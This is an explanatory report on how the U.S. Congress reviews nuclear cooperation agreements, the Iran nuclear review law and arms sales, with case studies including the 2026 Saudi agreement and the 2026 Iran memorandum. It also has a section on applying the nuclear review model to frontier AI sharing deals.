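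The agreement with Saudi Arabia shows how this worked in 2026:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days counted |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | The president submits the agreement during the summer recess | 0 |
| 14 September | The Senate returns and the count begins | 0 |
| 14 October | The 30 days of consultation end and the 60-day period begins | 30 |
| 15 October | Two senators file a resolution of disapproval | 31 |
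| 29 November | The Senate committee's 45 days with the resolution run out | 76 |
| 13 December | The review ends | 90 |

The review lasted 111 calendar days from submission. The count continued while members were at home campaigning for the midterm elections, so evidently neither chamber had formally adjourned. Congress could have paused the count by adopting an adjournment resolution, which does not need the president's signature. Opponents of the deal had fewer than 90 working days.

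Recesses can lengthen a review much more than this. On 12 January 1998, Bill Clinton sent Congress the certifications that a 1985 law on China required. The required wait of 30 days of continuous session lasted until 18 March, or 65 calendar days. The end of a Congress can cause an even longer delay. An agreement that reached Congress after the first days of October 2026 could not have completed 90 days before the new Congress met in January, and its review would have had to start again. After Barack Obama submitted a renewed agreement with Norway in June 2016, Congress was unsure that enough days remained, so it passed a law in December to approve the agreement directly.

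### Objection for some agreements, approval for others

An agreement that meets all nine conditions can take effect after the review unless Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval. Until 1985, Congress could block an agreement with a concurrent resolution. Amendments passed after *Chadha* changed this, and also added the 30-day consultation and a stricter rule for agreements that do not meet every condition.

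The president may exempt an agreement from any of the nine conditions if he finds that including the condition would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger national security. An exempt agreement cannot take effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution approving it. The president cannot save an exempt agreement with a veto, so negotiators have a strong reason to meet the conditions. Kerr and Nikitin report that every agreement now in force is non-exempt, although India's depends on a special statute.

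The fast-track rules help opponents in the Senate more than in the House. Each chamber should automatically receive a resolution at the start of the 60-day period, and both foreign affairs committees must hold hearings and make a recommendation. If a committee has not reported after 45 days, it loses control of the resolution. The Senate can then pass the resolution by a simple majority. The House has no special procedure for bringing the resolution to the floor, so it is unlikely to vote in time unless the majority party schedules a vote, as the Jewish Telegraphic Agency explains.

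### What can go abroad without a vote

A 123 agreement permits cooperation but does not oblige the United States to export anything. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still licenses each export of reactors or fuel. If the commission finds that an export fails the legal criteria, the president can overrule it after giving Congress 60 days of session to object. The act still lets Congress object by concurrent resolution, which is probably unconstitutional after *Chadha*.

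Under federal regulations known as Part 810, the secretary of energy can authorise American companies to help a foreign nuclear programme with reactor designs, operating information, staff training and fuel fabrication. The secretary must find that the help is not "inimical to the interest of the United States", obtain the State Department's agreement and consult the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the departments of commerce and defence. For China and Russia, the secretary must also consult the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Some transfers need no individual permission, especially those to countries on an approved list, which largely matches the list of countries with 123 agreements.

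Congress has no vote on any of this, and the recipient does not need a 123 agreement. During Donald Trump's first term, the Energy Department issued seven Part 810 authorisations for Saudi Arabia, which had no such agreement. The main legal limit on sharing information is Restricted Data, which covers information about designing nuclear weapons and producing their materials, unless the government has declassified it. The Commerce Department separately controls equipment with both nuclear and other uses, and it also does not require a 123 agreement.

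Later permissions under an existing agreement also get a lighter review. If a partner wants to enrich or reprocess American material, the energy secretary must usually publish a finding that this will not harm national security and wait 15 days. Reprocessing also requires a report to the foreign affairs committees. India's agreement has a stricter rule. When the two governments settled in 2010 how India would run two new reprocessing plants, Congress had 30 days of session to pass a joint resolution against the arrangement, but it did not pass one.

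### China, Russia and India

As of early December 2026, Congress had never blocked a 123 agreement by vote. It let even disputed agreements take effect, including a 1988 agreement with Japan that gave 30 years' advance consent for sending used fuel to Europe for reprocessing. But it has delayed agreements and attached conditions to them.

**China.** Ronald Reagan submitted the first nuclear cooperation agreement with China to Congress in 1985. Congress passed a joint resolution, which Reagan signed, that approved the agreement but barred export licences until the president certified that China would use the exports only for peaceful purposes and reported on its non-proliferation policies. After the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation and demanded a further certification. The agreement remained unusable for more than twelve years,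 until Clinton met these conditions in January 1998, after China had promised not to begin new nuclear projects with Iran.

The case suggests that Congress can achieve more with a conditional approval than with a disapproval, because a president will veto a resolution that kills his agreement but may accept one that postpones it. The conditions also gave later presidents something to bargain with. Congress was much less demanding about the replacement agreement, which took effect in October 2015, six months after the two governments signed it, and runs until 2045.

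**Russia.** American and Russian officials signed an agreement on 6 May 2008, and George W. Bush submitted it to Congress that month. In August Russia went to war with Georgia, and in September Bush withdrew the agreement from review. Obama resubmitted it in May 2010. Congress did not pass a resolution of disapproval, and the agreement entered into force on 11 January 2011.

It is hard to say how much Congress contributed to the delay, because many members opposed the agreement but Bush also had his own reasons for punishing Russia. Because of the review period, the agreement had not taken effect when the war began, so the president could put it aside without breaking a commitment. The agreement runs until 2041, and Kerr and Nikitin still listed it as active in September 2026, more than four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The executive can stop approving exports without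 ending the agreement.

**India.** India had built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it had tested them too late for American law to treat it as a recognised nuclear power. It would not open its whole nuclear programme to the IAEA, so it could not meet the condition on safeguards. Bush needed Congress to change the law before he could conclude an agreement. In December 2006 Congress passed a statute that let him waive several parts of the Atomic Energy Act but required Congress to approve the final agreement.

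President Bush submitted the agreement on 10 September 2008, too late for the usual review. Congress passed a law that approved it and set aside the normal review periods. The House voted 298 to 117 and the Senate 86 to 13, and Bush signed the law on 8 October, 28 days after he had sent the agreement. When Congress must vote to approve an agreement, a president who has the votes can move faster, because Congress can waive the review period. This agreement also had broad support in both parties, which an agreement with a rival might not have.

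### The Saudi agreement of 2026

The United States and Saudi Arabia discussed nuclear cooperation for more than a decade but could not agree, because Riyadh refused to give up enrichment and reprocessing or to accept the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extension of a country's agreement with the IAEA. Ordinary inspections cover places where a country has declared nuclear material. The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA finalised in 1997 after the discovery of secret weapons work in Iraq and North Korea, also gives inspectors access to sites such as centrifuge workshops and uranium mines, and helps them investigate suspected undeclared sites. Earlier administrations had insisted on these terms, and through the 2025 financial year Congress restricted some of the money that could support nuclear exports to the kingdom unless it accepted them, according to the Congressional Research Service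 (2026).

The second Trump administration dropped both demands. Neither is among the nine conditions, which Congress wrote almost twenty years before the protocol existed. A 2019 law bars the president from sending Congress the proliferation assessment for a country without the protocol, but the ban ends 90 days after he submits a report explaining why the agreement would serve national security. The administration sent that report in November 2025. American and Saudi ministers signed a 30-year agreement in July 2026, and Trump submitted it on 24 August as an ordinary agreement, which would take effect unless Congress blocked it.

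Instead of the protocol, the two governments negotiated their own safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out. According to an analysis of the text by the Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the deal, Saudi Arabia would have to list the "covered sites" where it works with the United States, describe the buildings there and give the agency a ten-year plan for its fuel activities. Inspectors could enter these sites with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already there. Elsewhere in the kingdom, they would have only the powers that an ordinary safeguards agreement gives them.

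Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, defended the deal by saying that the IAEA would do "elaborate monitoring, and we would know if there were anything different going on" (WPXI, *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*). His claim is reasonable for the covered sites but much weaker for the rest of the country, where a government would presumably put any secret programme.

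Enrichment is the other main dispute. The agreement provides for a two-year study of an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia under American control, and it leaves open enrichment of up to 20%. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association points out that reaching 20% takes most of the work needed to reach the 90% used in weapons. Trump has denied that the deal allows enrichment, which is true only in that the United States would have to approve it first. According to The Pulse of NH's *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal*, two side letters remain classified, and lawmakers including Republican senators John Kennedy and Rand Paul asked the administration to release them. The lawmakers knew of no earlier peaceful nuclear agreement with such secret letters.

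Critics want Saudi Arabia to meet the "gold standard", a promise to forgo enrichment and reprocessing. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) accepted it in 2009, but most American partners have not, and the Atomic Energy Act does not require it. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, says that every American agreement since 1997 has included the Additional Protocol. He is nearly right, but Brazil signed its agreement in October 1997 and has never accepted the protocol, and India negotiated its agreement before it had a protocol. A Saudi agreement without the protocol would still be unusual, especially since the crown prince said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would build a bomb "as soon as possible" if Iran did.

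The concession may also extend to other countries. Under its agreement, the UAE is entitled to terms no less favourable than its neighbours', so it could ask to renegotiate its own restrictions.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who as a senator had proposed a law with Markey to require both the protocol and the gold standard, argued that Saudi Arabia could otherwise have turned to China or Russia. The kingdom has asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first reactors. Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, replied that Russia and China support the Additional Protocol too. But a government can support the protocol in general and still sell reactors without requiring it, so Russia and China might not have required it of Saudi Arabia.

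Representative Gregory Meeks introduced a resolution of disapproval in the House in September. Merkley and Markey filed theirs in the Senate on 15 October, which allowed them to force a vote after 29 November, when the election was over, according to the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). That left both chambers only two weeks to act. Jewish Insider's *Merkley, Markey move to force vote on Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) reports that Merkley accused the administration of timing the submission around the recesses and acknowledged that the House could not vote before the deadline.

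The Senate had still not voted on 3 December. ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026) reports that congressional aides in both parties expected a close result but doubted that opponents could override a veto. It puts the end of the review a day later, on 14 December. Kennedy, one of the Republicans who were not persuaded, called the idea that the Saudis would use the technology peacefully "an adorable thought". No House vote was expected, so even a Senate majority against the agreement would not stop it.

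After the review ends, the two governments must still exchange letters before the agreement takes effect. Trump has said that he will not complete the deal until Saudi Arabia joins the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, though the signed text does not mention this condition. The condition gives him a reason to delay the exchange for as long as he likes, while Congress has only one fixed period in which to object.

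Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and Merkley and Markey have promised to keep trying to stop or tighten the agreement. By then they will need a new law, which Trump can veto. They have also asked the administration to promise in writing that it will not transfer enrichment technology after the two-year study without a second review and vote. The administration had not agreed by early December.

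### How well the model fits AI

Section 123 is the closest existing model for reviewing a deal to share frontier AI with a rival. Like frontier AI, nuclear technology has large civilian markets and military uses, and Congress has applied this law to China and Russia. The law lets the government agree on a general framework with another state and still decide on each export separately. American nuclear exports must stop if the president determines that a partner has materially broken the agreement, or that a partner without recognised nuclear weapons has tested a device or ended its IAEA safeguards. The president can waive this rule, but Congress then has 60 days of session to overturn the waiver by joint resolution.

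Congress would have to pass a new law to apply this procedure to AI, and the nine conditions would be hard to adapt because most of them depend on controlling physical material. Inspectors can weigh uranium, seal the store that holds it and measure its enrichment. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, are a computer file. A partner required to return them could keep a copy, and the United States might never find out if the partner shared it.

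The condition on anything built with sensitive American technology would be even harder to enforce. For AI, it would have to cover every model that a partner trained with the help of the shared one. An enrichment plant is full of specialised equipment, and inspectors can often tell whose design it follows, but a trained model may contain no clear evidence of what its developers learned from another one. AI also has no agreed equivalent of the difference between 5% and 90% enrichment, which lets inspectors see when a civilian programme is approaching a military one.

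AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA, which had been inspecting nuclear sites for decades before most of the current agreements took effect. The Saudi dispute shows that having an inspectorate is not enough, since the two sides disagree mainly about whether inspectors can look beyond the sites a government has declared. An AI inspectorate would face that problem from the start, because secret development by a rival would be one of the main worries about any pooling deal.

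Advanced chips fit the nuclear model better because they are physical objects, few companies can make them, and the largest data centres are hard to hide. A law could set conditions on where a partner keeps American chips, who may use them and when it must return them, although inspectors would still struggle to tell what the chips were computing.

Section 123 was also written for deals in which one country supplies the technology and the other receives it, and its nine conditions bind only the recipient. In a pooling deal both sides would contribute, and a rival that handed over its own research would probably demand the same inspection and consent rights over American work. Members of Congress might then object more to the United States accepting those terms than to the technology it shared.

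The nuclear rules are strictest for hardware and fuel, while the energy secretary can authorise the transfer of much of the know-how without a vote in Congress. This makes some sense for nuclear weapons, because a country that knows how to make one still needs the uranium or plutonium. Joint AI development would consist largely of sharing know-how, so a review law that copied the nuclear exemptions would leave much of the important sharing unreviewed.

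## What did the Iran nuclear review law do in 2015 and 2026?

Section 123 did not apply to a nuclear deal with Iran, because the deal would lift economic sanctions and involve no American exports. In May 2015, while the talks were still going on, Congress added a separate review procedure to the Atomic Energy Act. Barack Obama followed the new law, INARA, that summer, and his deal survived. In June 2026 Donald Trump signed a preliminary agreement with Iran. Lawyers who had served presidents of both parties thought INARA covered it, but the administration relaxed sanctions without waiting for Congress.

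### What the law covers and what it suspends

Congress has written many sanctions on Iran into law, but most of those laws let the president waive the sanctions if he finds that doing so serves the national interest. A president could therefore promise Iran relief and deliver it without a vote in Congress. INARA suspends this power while Congress reviews the deal.

The act covers any agreement "related to the nuclear program of Iran" under which the United States commits itself to act. This includes non-binding commitments such as Obama's deal, along with annexes, side agreements and technical understandings.

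The *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* gives the president five calendar days after reaching a nuclear agreement with Iran to send it to the leaders and relevant committees of both chambers of Congress. He must certify that it meets American non-proliferation aims and does not jeopardise American security. The secretary of state must add a report on whether the United States could tell if Iran was cheating, and must assume that Iran could use every method of concealment the agreement does not expressly forbid.

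Congress then has 30 calendar days to review the agreement. The period was 60 days only for an agreement sent between 10 July and 7 September 2015. Heitshusen and Beth (2015), in *Procedures for Congressional Action in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran*, suggest that Congress wanted to ensure it had enough time around its August recess. Recesses can pause the review period for 123 agreements but not the one under INARA.

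From the moment the president reaches an agreement until the review ends, he may not waive or reduce statutory sanctions, or refrain from applying them, under that agreement. The review can end in three ways:

- Congress enacts a joint resolution in favour of the agreement, and relief can begin at once.
- Congress enacts a joint resolution against it, and the president may not give the relief.
- Congress enacts neither, and relief can begin when the period ends, as far as the sanctions laws allow.

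A resolution of disapproval stops the sanctions relief but does not cancel the agreement. Under the act, the agreement can begin without any vote in Congress, and the other American promises would still apply. But Heitshusen and Beth thought Iran would almost certainly abandon a deal that no longer brought it relief.

If both chambers pass a disapproval resolution, the ban on sanctions relief lasts up to 12 more days while the president considers it, and another 10 days if he vetoes it. But the act doesn't fast-track the resolution, so 41 senators who oppose it can keep it from a vote. A resolution against a 123 agreement can pass the Senate with a simple majority. Some commentators in 2026 said disapproval had expedited procedures, but Congress provided those only for a later stage.

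After the review, the president must certify every 90 days that Iran is fully carrying out the agreement, has cured any material breach, and has not significantly advanced a weapons programme. He must also certify that the sanctions relief is proportionate to what Iran has done and vital to American security. If he does not certify, or reports an uncured breach, party leaders in either chamber have 60 days to introduce a bill restoring the sanctions. The act fixes the bill's wording, limits debate to two hours in the House and ten in the Senate, and bars amendments, so a simple majority can pass it, though the president can still veto it.

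The president therefore controls when the fast track opens. Trump opened it in October 2017 by refusing to certify the 2015 deal, but Congress let the 60 days pass without restoring the sanctions. He withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018.

### Why Obama did not send the Senate a treaty

Republicans held 54 Senate seats in 2015, 20 more than they needed to defeat a treaty. In July, Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee that it had become "physically impossible" to get treaties through the Senate. He had seen a convention on the rights of disabled people fall five votes short in 2012, although it would have required little or no change to American law.

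The administration also had reasons besides the vote count to choose a non-binding deal. It could keep its commitments by using waivers that Congress had already written into the sanctions laws, so it did not need a new law. Such a deal also left the United States free to restore sanctions quickly if Iran cheated.

Some legal scholars thought this stretched the waivers too far. They argued that Congress had written the waivers as exceptions to a policy of sanctions, and that a president who used them all together to end the sanctions was replacing that policy with his own. They compared him to Truman in the steel seizure case, where most of the justices relied on the plan Congress had already made for labour disputes. The objection is serious, but the statutes did not limit how many waivers a president could issue at once.

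Forty-seven Republican senators, led by Tom Cotton of Arkansas, published an open letter to Iran's leaders on 9 March 2015. They wrote that without Congress's approval the deal would be only an executive agreement, which the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen". Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replied that revoking it would violate international law. The next president, Donald Trump, withdrew from the deal in May 2018.

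Bob Corker, the Tennessee Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, did not sign the letter. He was gathering Democratic support for a review bill and needed a lot of it because Obama had threatened a veto. An early draft published by Al-Monitor gave Congress 60 days for every review. In April Corker agreed with Ben Cardin, the committee's senior Democrat, to cut this to 30 days for most agreements and to drop a requirement that the president certify Iran was not supporting terrorism against Americans. Obama then said he would sign the bill.

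The Senate passed the review law on 7 May 2015 by 98 votes to 1, and the House followed a week later by 400 to 25. The Congressional Record shows that the Senate had replaced the entire text of a bill about volunteer firefighters and the health insurance law, and the House accepted the new text. Senator Cotton cast the only Senate vote against it. He wanted any nuclear agreement with an adversary to come to the Senate as a treaty.

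### The vote that never came

Iran and the six powers announced the JCPOA on 14 July 2015. Obama sent it to Congress on 19 July, which gave members until 17 September to review it. Iran had agreed to limit uranium enrichment, mostly for ten to fifteen years, and to accept close inspection. In return, the other side would lift nuclear-related sanctions once inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps.

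Opponents objected that the limits would expire, that Iran could hold up access to a suspicious site for as long as 24 days, and that it would spend the money on missiles and armed groups abroad. Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, opposed the deal for similar reasons. Supporters answered that rejecting the deal would not produce a better one. Sanctions had hurt Iran because other countries joined in, and those countries had accepted the deal. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously on 20 July, one day after Congress received the text, although Corker and Cardin had asked Obama to delay that vote.

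The House handled the review differently from the Senate. House Republicans argued that the review period had not begun because Congress had never received the IAEA's separate, confidential arrangements with Iran about its past weapons work. On 10 September the House passed a resolution to that effect. The next day it voted 269 to 162 against a measure approving the JCPOA, but the vote did not affect the sanctions relief. The House never voted on a resolution of disapproval.

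In the Senate, Republican leaders tried to pass a resolution of disapproval. By 2 September, 34 senators had declared their support for the deal, enough to sustain a veto. By 10 September, 42 senators backed the deal, and a motion to end debate on the resolution failed 58 to 42, two votes short of the 60 it needed. All 54 Republicans and four Democrats voted for the motion. Two more attempts failed the following week, the review period ran out, and Obama never had to use his veto.

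Iran then shipped out 98% of its enriched uranium and filled the core of a reactor with concrete, as Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* (2026) recounts. The United States suspended its nuclear-related sanctions on foreign companies that dealt with Iran only after the IAEA confirmed these steps in January 2016.

### Did Congress give its power away?

Cotton and other conservative critics argued that INARA reversed the Constitution's requirement for treaties. As a treaty, the JCPOA would have needed 67 Senate votes in favour, and it had 42. Under INARA the opponents needed 67, so the deal went ahead even though majorities in both chambers opposed it. The act may also have strengthened Obama's legal position. It let the president use his waivers if Congress passed no resolution, so it was hard to claim that he was acting against Congress's will when he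 did.

Supporters compared the act with what would have happened without it. Obama was not going to submit the deal as a treaty, no court was likely to make him, and he could have started issuing sanctions waivers as soon as the deal's terms allowed. INARA gave Congress the full text, a report on verification, a guaranteed period without new sanctions relief, and a reason for every senator to take a public position. It also required regular certifications afterwards, which became important in 2017.

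I find the supporters' comparison more realistic. Congress could have removed the waivers from the sanctions laws, but Obama would have vetoed that too, so his opponents would have needed two-thirds in any case. That hurdle existed before INARA, because earlier Congresses had given presidents the waivers and, after *Chadha*, Congress could take them back only with a president's signature or a veto override. The critics are right that the lack of a fast track for disapproval mattered, since one would have forced Obama to veto the resolution in public. But with only 58 senators against him, he would still have won.

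### The memorandum of June 2026

INARA has no expiry date, and it stayed in force after Trump left the JCPOA. He began new talks with Iran in his second term, but American or Israeli attacks interrupted them in June 2025 and again in February 2026, when the war began. A ceasefire followed in April. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a three-page, 14-point memorandum meant to end the war and start 60 days of talks on a final deal.

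In the memorandum, Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to leave its nuclear programme unchanged during the talks. It also agreed to at least dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, by a method still to be settled. The United States promised to begin lifting its naval blockade at once, work on a $300 billion reconstruction plan, have the Treasury "immediately" issue waivers for Iranian oil exports, and end all American sanctions in a final deal. The law firm Gibson Dunn warned clients in *US-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) that the president could not keep some of these promises unless Congress changed the law.

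Senators of both parties had already said that Congress must review the agreement, according to Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026). John Thune, the Republican majority leader, thought its nuclear terms triggered legal duties to inform Congress and that a vote on disapproval might follow. Jewish Insider's *Top Senate Republicans say they’re in the dark about the U.S. deal* (2026) noted that Vice President JD Vance was describing the nuclear questions as a matter for the next round of talks, which might be a way around the act.

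Trump said at the G7 summit that he would send Congress the memorandum, and the administration did so on 18 June. That week Vance told reporters that the administration was "quite confident" it could lift the sanctions temporarily without going to Congress. He cited a Justice Department opinion, according to FDD Action's *Urgent Questions for Congress on the Iran MOU* (2026). FDD Action is the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank that favours heavy pressure on Iran.

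On 22 June the Treasury issued General License X, which let Iran produce and sell oil for 60 days and receive payment in dollars. FDD's *Treasury License for Iranian Petroleum Is Unwise* (2026) estimated that the licence freed 67 million barrels of stranded oil, worth $8 to $9 billion, and allowed further exports worth up to $135 million a day. If INARA applied, the licence came on the fourth day of a 30-day ban.

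| | JCPOA, 2015 | Memorandum, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement reached | 14 July | 17 June |
| Text sent to Congress | 19 July | 18 June |
| Verification report and certification | Sent with the text | No public sign of either |
| Length of review under INARA | 60 days | 30 days |
| First new sanctions relief | January 2016, after the review | 22 June, during the review |
| Votes on the agreement | House rejected approval, 162–269; Senate cloture on disapproval failed, 58–42 | Apparently none |

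In *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (International Law and Security Forum, 2026), Orde Kittrie, a former State Department lawyer who also works with FDD, lists what else was missing. Vance had spoken of "gentlemen's agreements" with Iran, some of them written, and Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff had reportedly mentioned a side letter inviting IAEA inspectors to Iran's nuclear sites. INARA requires the president to send such documents to Congress too. Under the House Republicans' 2015 argument, the review would not have started, and the ban on relief would have had no end date.

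### Did the act apply?

The administration kept the Justice Department's opinion from Congress and the public, so critics had to guess at the reasoning. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who ran the office responsible for such opinions under George W. Bush, examined the likely arguments in Executive Functions' *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions*.

The administration could argue that the memorandum only scheduled nuclear talks and settled nothing about the nuclear programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026), written before the text was public, gave this argument some support. It suggested that a mere promise to negotiate, or a text whose obligations nobody could verify, might plausibly fall outside the act, though it added that Congress may have meant to review such texts too. The memorandum contains almost nothing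 about verification. But Iran made two promises that took effect immediately, to build no weapons and to leave its programme as it was, and Goldsmith thought these were enough to bring the memorandum under the act. His reading fits the act better, because Congress defined a covered agreement by its subject and by what the United States undertakes to do, and asked for a report on verification to find out when it was weak.

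Goldsmith thought the administration's best argument might be that Congress wrote INARA only for the 2015 deal. Several passages do refer to that negotiation, but the main duties apply to "the President" and to any agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had also cited INARA in May 2025 when he spoke of Congress's role in reviewing a new deal.

Two other arguments look weaker. One is that the ban on relief starts only when a president chooses to submit an agreement under INARA. Goldsmith answered that the ban also covers the five days allowed for submitting it, so a president cannot avoid the ban by not submitting the agreement. The other is that the act interferes with the president's power to conduct diplomacy. But Congress grants the power to waive statutory sanctions, and Goldsmith knew of no Supreme Court decision that lets a president ignore the conditions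 on such a power because they hamper a negotiation.

Alpert (2026), in *Decoding the Treasury Department's Actions on Iran*, explains that the Treasury issued the licence under the emergency powers law that lets presidents impose sanctions on their own authority. There was no sign that the State Department had waived the sanctions Congress had imposed by statute. INARA bans relief only from "statutory sanctions" and does not define the term, so the administration might have claimed that it had merely relaxed its own rules. FDD replied that the act also forbids a president to refrain from applying statutory sanctions. Buyers of Iranian oil were still exposed to those sanctions on paper, so the licence made sense to them only if the government did not intend to enforce the sanctions.

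In Small Wars Journal's *Why Hasn’t the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (2026), Kittrie and Duncan Hollis wrote that they disagreed about Iran policy but agreed that the administration had to comply with INARA or explain why it did not apply. Tess Bridgeman, a White House lawyer under Obama, concluded in Just Security that the memorandum "easily" fitted the act's definition, although she welcomed the memorandum itself.

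### The case for repeal

Bridgeman proposed repealing the act because she saw problems with all three of Trump's options. He could ignore the law and withhold the memorandum from Congress, or he could submit it and ignore the ban on relief. Either would damage the rule of law. He could also obey the law, but that would delay the immediate relief he had promised by about 35 days (five for transmission and 30 for review), and the ceasefire might collapse.

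She argued that Congress had designed INARA to give opponents of the JCPOA a chance to block it, and had not foreseen a deal that combined a ceasefire with nuclear terms. In 2015 Iran was already receiving some sanctions relief under an interim agreement, and the act let that relief continue during the review, but it has no such exception for later interim deals. She wanted Congress to repeal the act, or at least to allow relief during the review period.

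The strength of this argument depends on whether Iran would have waited for sanctions relief. The JCPOA fitted the review easily because Iran had to act first and the relief came months later. American negotiators in 2026 knew the law and still promised waivers on the day of signing. INARA restricts only sanctions relief, so they could have offered just the end of the blockade at first. But a government negotiating the end of a war may not be able to dictate the order of concessions. Bridgeman's narrower proposal would cover that case without abolishing the review.

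FDD Action drew the opposite lesson and wanted any final deal submitted to Congress under INARA or to the Senate as a treaty. It argued that only a treaty could bind the next president, citing Trump's own withdrawal from the JCPOA.

### Who could have stopped it

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. Goldsmith doubted that Congress or its members would have standing, because the act does not authorise them to sue and gives them a legislative remedy instead. A company that competed with Iranian oil sellers might have lost money, but it would have had to prove that the licence caused the loss and that an injunction would reverse it. He thought a better case might arise if one party to a contract argued that INARA had made the deal unlawful, though he was not sure this would happen.

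Trump lost the Supreme Court case over his tariffs earlier in 2026. Executive Functions' *The Iran Deal in the Context of the President's Astonishing Foreign Affairs Powers* mentions the case as an exception to the general rule that courts stay out of foreign affairs. Importers had paid the tariffs and could sue for refunds, but it is much harder to find anyone with such a direct loss when a president lifts a sanction.

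The administration itself ended the relief on 7 July, when the Treasury revoked the licence after 15 days as fighting resumed and the memorandum collapsed. According to Paul Weiss' *OFAC Temporarily Authorizes Certain Iranian Oil Transactions* (2026), companies had until 17 July to wind down business under the licence, and any payment to a sanctioned party had to go into a frozen account in the United States. The 30-day review would have ended on 18 July, so on the critics' reading INARA allowed no relief at any point during the licence or the wind-down period. The Treasury later sanctioned ships and companies for the kind of trade it had permitted in June. Alpert expected companies to be wary of any similar licence, and thought that formal waivers of the statutory sanctions would help to reassure them.

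Neither chamber seems to have voted on the memorandum. The Senate began a two-week recess on 25 June, which took up much of the 30-day review period, and Trump could have vetoed any disapproval. The administration's position also deprived Congress of its later powers. According to the Congressional Research Service, if a president does not submit an agreement under INARA, Congress loses the compliance reports and the fast track for restoring sanctions.

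Congress voted repeatedly on the war instead. The Senate rejected a war powers resolution on 16 June by 48 votes to 47, according to CBS News' *Senate rejects latest resolution to limit Trump's Iran war powers*, and adopted the House's resolution a week later. The next day the Senate rejected another resolution, after Trump had complained privately to Republican senators that such votes weakened his position with Iran. In July, after the memorandum had collapsed, the House passed a new resolution by 214 votes to 208 and the Senate voted down a similar one within hours, as i24NEWS's *US Senate rejects War Powers Resolution 49-47* reports.

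These votes are a poor guide to what Congress thought of the memorandum, because a senator who opposed the war had good reason to favour a deal that would end it. On 23 June, Rand Paul of Kentucky voted to end the war. The next day he voted "present", saying he wanted to give Trump "more space and leverage to negotiate a lasting peace", according to The Indian Express' *Trump wins as US Senate rejects fresh Iran war powers resolution* (2026).

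## Do review laws stop deals or change them in advance?

Congress has never voted down a nuclear cooperation agreement, and in 2015 it could not stop the Iran deal. Its reviews may still affect deals if presidents drop or change them to avoid a fight. Arms sales are the best place to look for this effect, because Congress has reviewed them one by one since 1974. By May 2022 members had introduced 274 resolutions against particular sales, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022). None blocked a sale, but presidents delayed or changed several after Congress objected.

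### A public review and a private one

Section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act requires the president to notify Congress before a major arms sale. For most buyers this means "major defense equipment" worth $14 million or more, or other weapons and services worth at least $50 million. Congress then has 30 calendar days to object. If the buyer is a NATO member, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel or New Zealand, Congress has 15 days and the thresholds are higher. Both periods include recesses. The sale can go ahead unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it, which the president can veto.

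The Senate can act quickly on a resolution to block an arms sale. Its Foreign Relations Committee has ten days to report on the resolution, and after that a senator who supports it can ask the full Senate to take it up. The law limits debate to ten hours and bars amendments, so opponents of the sale need only a simple majority. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026), the law gives House members no similar way to get a resolution out of committee, so the majority party there can prevent a vote.

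Much of the bargaining over arms sales happens in private, before Congress receives formal notice. In February 1976 the Defense Department promised Congress classified advance notice of major sales. Since 2012 the State Department has told the two foreign affairs committees about a sale 20 to 40 days before the formal notice, depending on the weapon and the buyer. Members can then ask questions or place a hold on the sale. Holds are a custom, and the department may legally send the formal notice despite one. But its inspector general reported in 2020 that it generally does not if a member has placed a hold over significant concerns, presumably because it needs the committees' goodwill on other matters.

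An official told a House hearing in 2017 that the private stage lets Congress raise concerns without harming relations with the buyer. The secrecy also makes the committees' influence hard to measure, because a weapon can be dropped from an order without anyone outside learning that Congress objected.

### What happened to the contested sales

The number of resolutions is a poor guide to how often Congress seriously tried to stop a sale. Senators introduced 61 of the 274 on one day, 7 September 1976, apparently filing some of them twice, and neither chamber passed any of them. Only three of the 172 concurrent resolutions ever got out of committee. The few sales that Congress seriously fought over are more informative, and the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024) covers most of them.

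| Sale | Action in Congress | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Radar planes and missiles for Saudi Arabia, 1981 | House against, 301–111; Senate in favour, 52–48 | Went ahead after Reagan made written commitments |
| Arms for Jordan, 1985 | A joint resolution became law | Reagan postponed the sale until at least early 1986 |
| Missiles for Saudi Arabia, 1986 | Senate against, 73–22; House against, 356–62; Senate override failed, 66–34 | Went ahead without the Stinger missiles |
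| F-16 fighters for Pakistan, 2016 | An attempt to force a vote failed | Offer expired after Congress objected to using American aid to pay for it |
| 22 transfers to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan, 2019 | Senate against all 22; House against three | Trump vetoed the three resolutions, and the Senate failed to override him |

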